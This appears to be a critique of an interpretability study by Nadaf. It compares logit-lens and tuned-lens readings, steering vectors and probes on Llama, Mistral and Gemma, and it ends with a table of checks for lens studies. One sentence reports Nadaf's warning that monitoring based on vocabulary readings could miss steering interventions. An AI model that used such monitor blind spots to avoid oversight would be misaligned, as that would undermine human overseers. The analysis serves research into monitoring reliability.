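On the capitals task in the base version of Llama, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy with the best prompt wording. But the capital appeared in the lens's top ten for only 5.6% of examples, even at the lens's best layer.

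However, these lens readings come from prompts without worked examples or the added vector. On such prompts, Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time. In seven of the ten combinations where steering worked but the lens failed, the unsteered model's accuracy was below 10%. The lens may have accurately shown no answer because the model wasn't about to give one.

The other three combinations involve naming a word's first letter. The model's reply counted as correct if the letter appeared anywhere in up to three tokens, so repeating the word would probably have passed. The lens, by contrast, was scored on its ranking of the exact token.

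Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, which is the fairer comparison. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, the lens then ranked an object's correct colour in the top ten for 91.8% of examples, up from 1.2%. In base Llama, the figure for capitals was at most 7.8% at any layer.

The Llama result is hard to accept as reported because the lens reading at the last layer is the model's own next-token output. If the readings included that layer and used equally effective steering, the model must have produced some other token before the capital, or the scoring must have used the wrong token, such as "Paris" without the preceding space. Recording the rank of the token the steered model produced would settle this.

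Nadaf tested whether a simplified tuned lens could recover the answers that the logit lens missed. Its translator gave each coordinate its own scale and offset, and was trained to match the final hidden state by squared error. For this check, Nadaf counted 14 combinations where steering worked but the logit lens failed, and the translator made the answer readable in only one of them.

But a translator of this form cannot move information between coordinates, so it doesn't test whether the answer lies in a direction the unembedding matrix doesn't read. Outliers may also have interfered, because training stopped when the total squared error no longer improved, and a few large coordinates can dominate that total. Nadaf found that layers with larger corrections tended to become less readable.

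He then trained a non-linear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and compared it with a control probe trained on shuffled answers, similar to the control tasks for linear probes. The non-linear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten combinations. In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the correct first letter was among its top ten predictions for 91.2% of examples, compared with 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the lens can miss information that is present.

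Nadaf describes the remaining five as invisible to every decoder he tried, which is weak evidence that the information was absent. Three of the five involve object colours, and there are only about eight colours, so a probe can get nearly all of the colours into its top ten without using the hidden state. The control did slightly better than the real probe.

The probe also has to learn each answer from examples, and many test answers probably never occurred in training. For past tenses in base Llama, the probe succeeded on 5.6% of examples and the logit lens on 67.8%.

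An empty reading therefore has several possible causes. The model may not be computing the answer, the answer may come after the next token, or the hidden state may hold the information in a form that the lens can't decode. The function vectors decoded to mostly unrelated tokens even when they steered the model with over 90% accuracy. They may specify an operation, such as naming the capital, rather than a particular answer. Nadaf warns that safety monitoring based on vocabulary readings could miss such interventions.

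### Checks for a lens study

Some errors are detectable without changing the model's computation. The checks below resemble the controls for probes, but they apply to the readings themselves.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Report sink tokens separately | A massive activation distorts a few readings and, through them, the average |
| Count the distinct top tokens | The lens gives nearly the same words for every text |
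| Decode the average hidden state | A word ranks high because of what all texts share at that layer |
| Set outliers to their mean, and random coordinates to theirs | The reading depends on how an outlier varies, for example with position |
| Compare two lenses | The result depends on how one lens works |

Separating sink tokens from ordinary tokens matters most for short prompts. If a lens is correct on 60% of ordinary tokens and always wrong on the first token, its accuracy is 54% on 10-token prompts and 59.9% on 1,000-token prompts.

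Counting how many different tokens a lens ranks first can expose cases like the sparse Jacobian lens on GPT-2, which ranked only nine different tokens first over 60 prompts. The final output's count on the same texts is a useful baseline. Early layers can have a low count simply because they contain little information about the next token.

Averaging hidden states cancels most of what differs between texts, so the average is often a much shorter vector, which the final normalisation then enlarges. If the average has a root mean square of 0.1 and individual hidden states have one of 1, the shared part looks ten times as strong as it does in a normal reading. Dividing the average by the typical divisor for individual hidden states avoids this. The researcher should also leave sink tokens out of the average, because a single massive activation may otherwise dominate it.

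The outlier check uses the edit suggested for the logit lens, which changes only the lens's copy of the hidden state. Setting a persistent outlier to its mean at the same layer removes its variation but keeps its constant effect on the reading. If the top words stay the same, they don't depend on that variation, but the constant effect could still favour common words. Setting the outlier to its final-layer mean instead tests for this. For a massive activation, the final-layer mean should be calculated from sink tokens only.

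If a word appears in the tuned lens several layers before it appears in the logit lens, the tuned lens's translator may have corrected for drift or predicted what later layers compute. Agreement between the two lenses is limited evidence that a reading is accurate, because both use the same final normalisation and unembedding matrix, and an outlier can distort both readings in the same way. LatentLens is a more independent comparison because it matches hidden states with those of known texts, although large coordinates can distort its similarity scores too.
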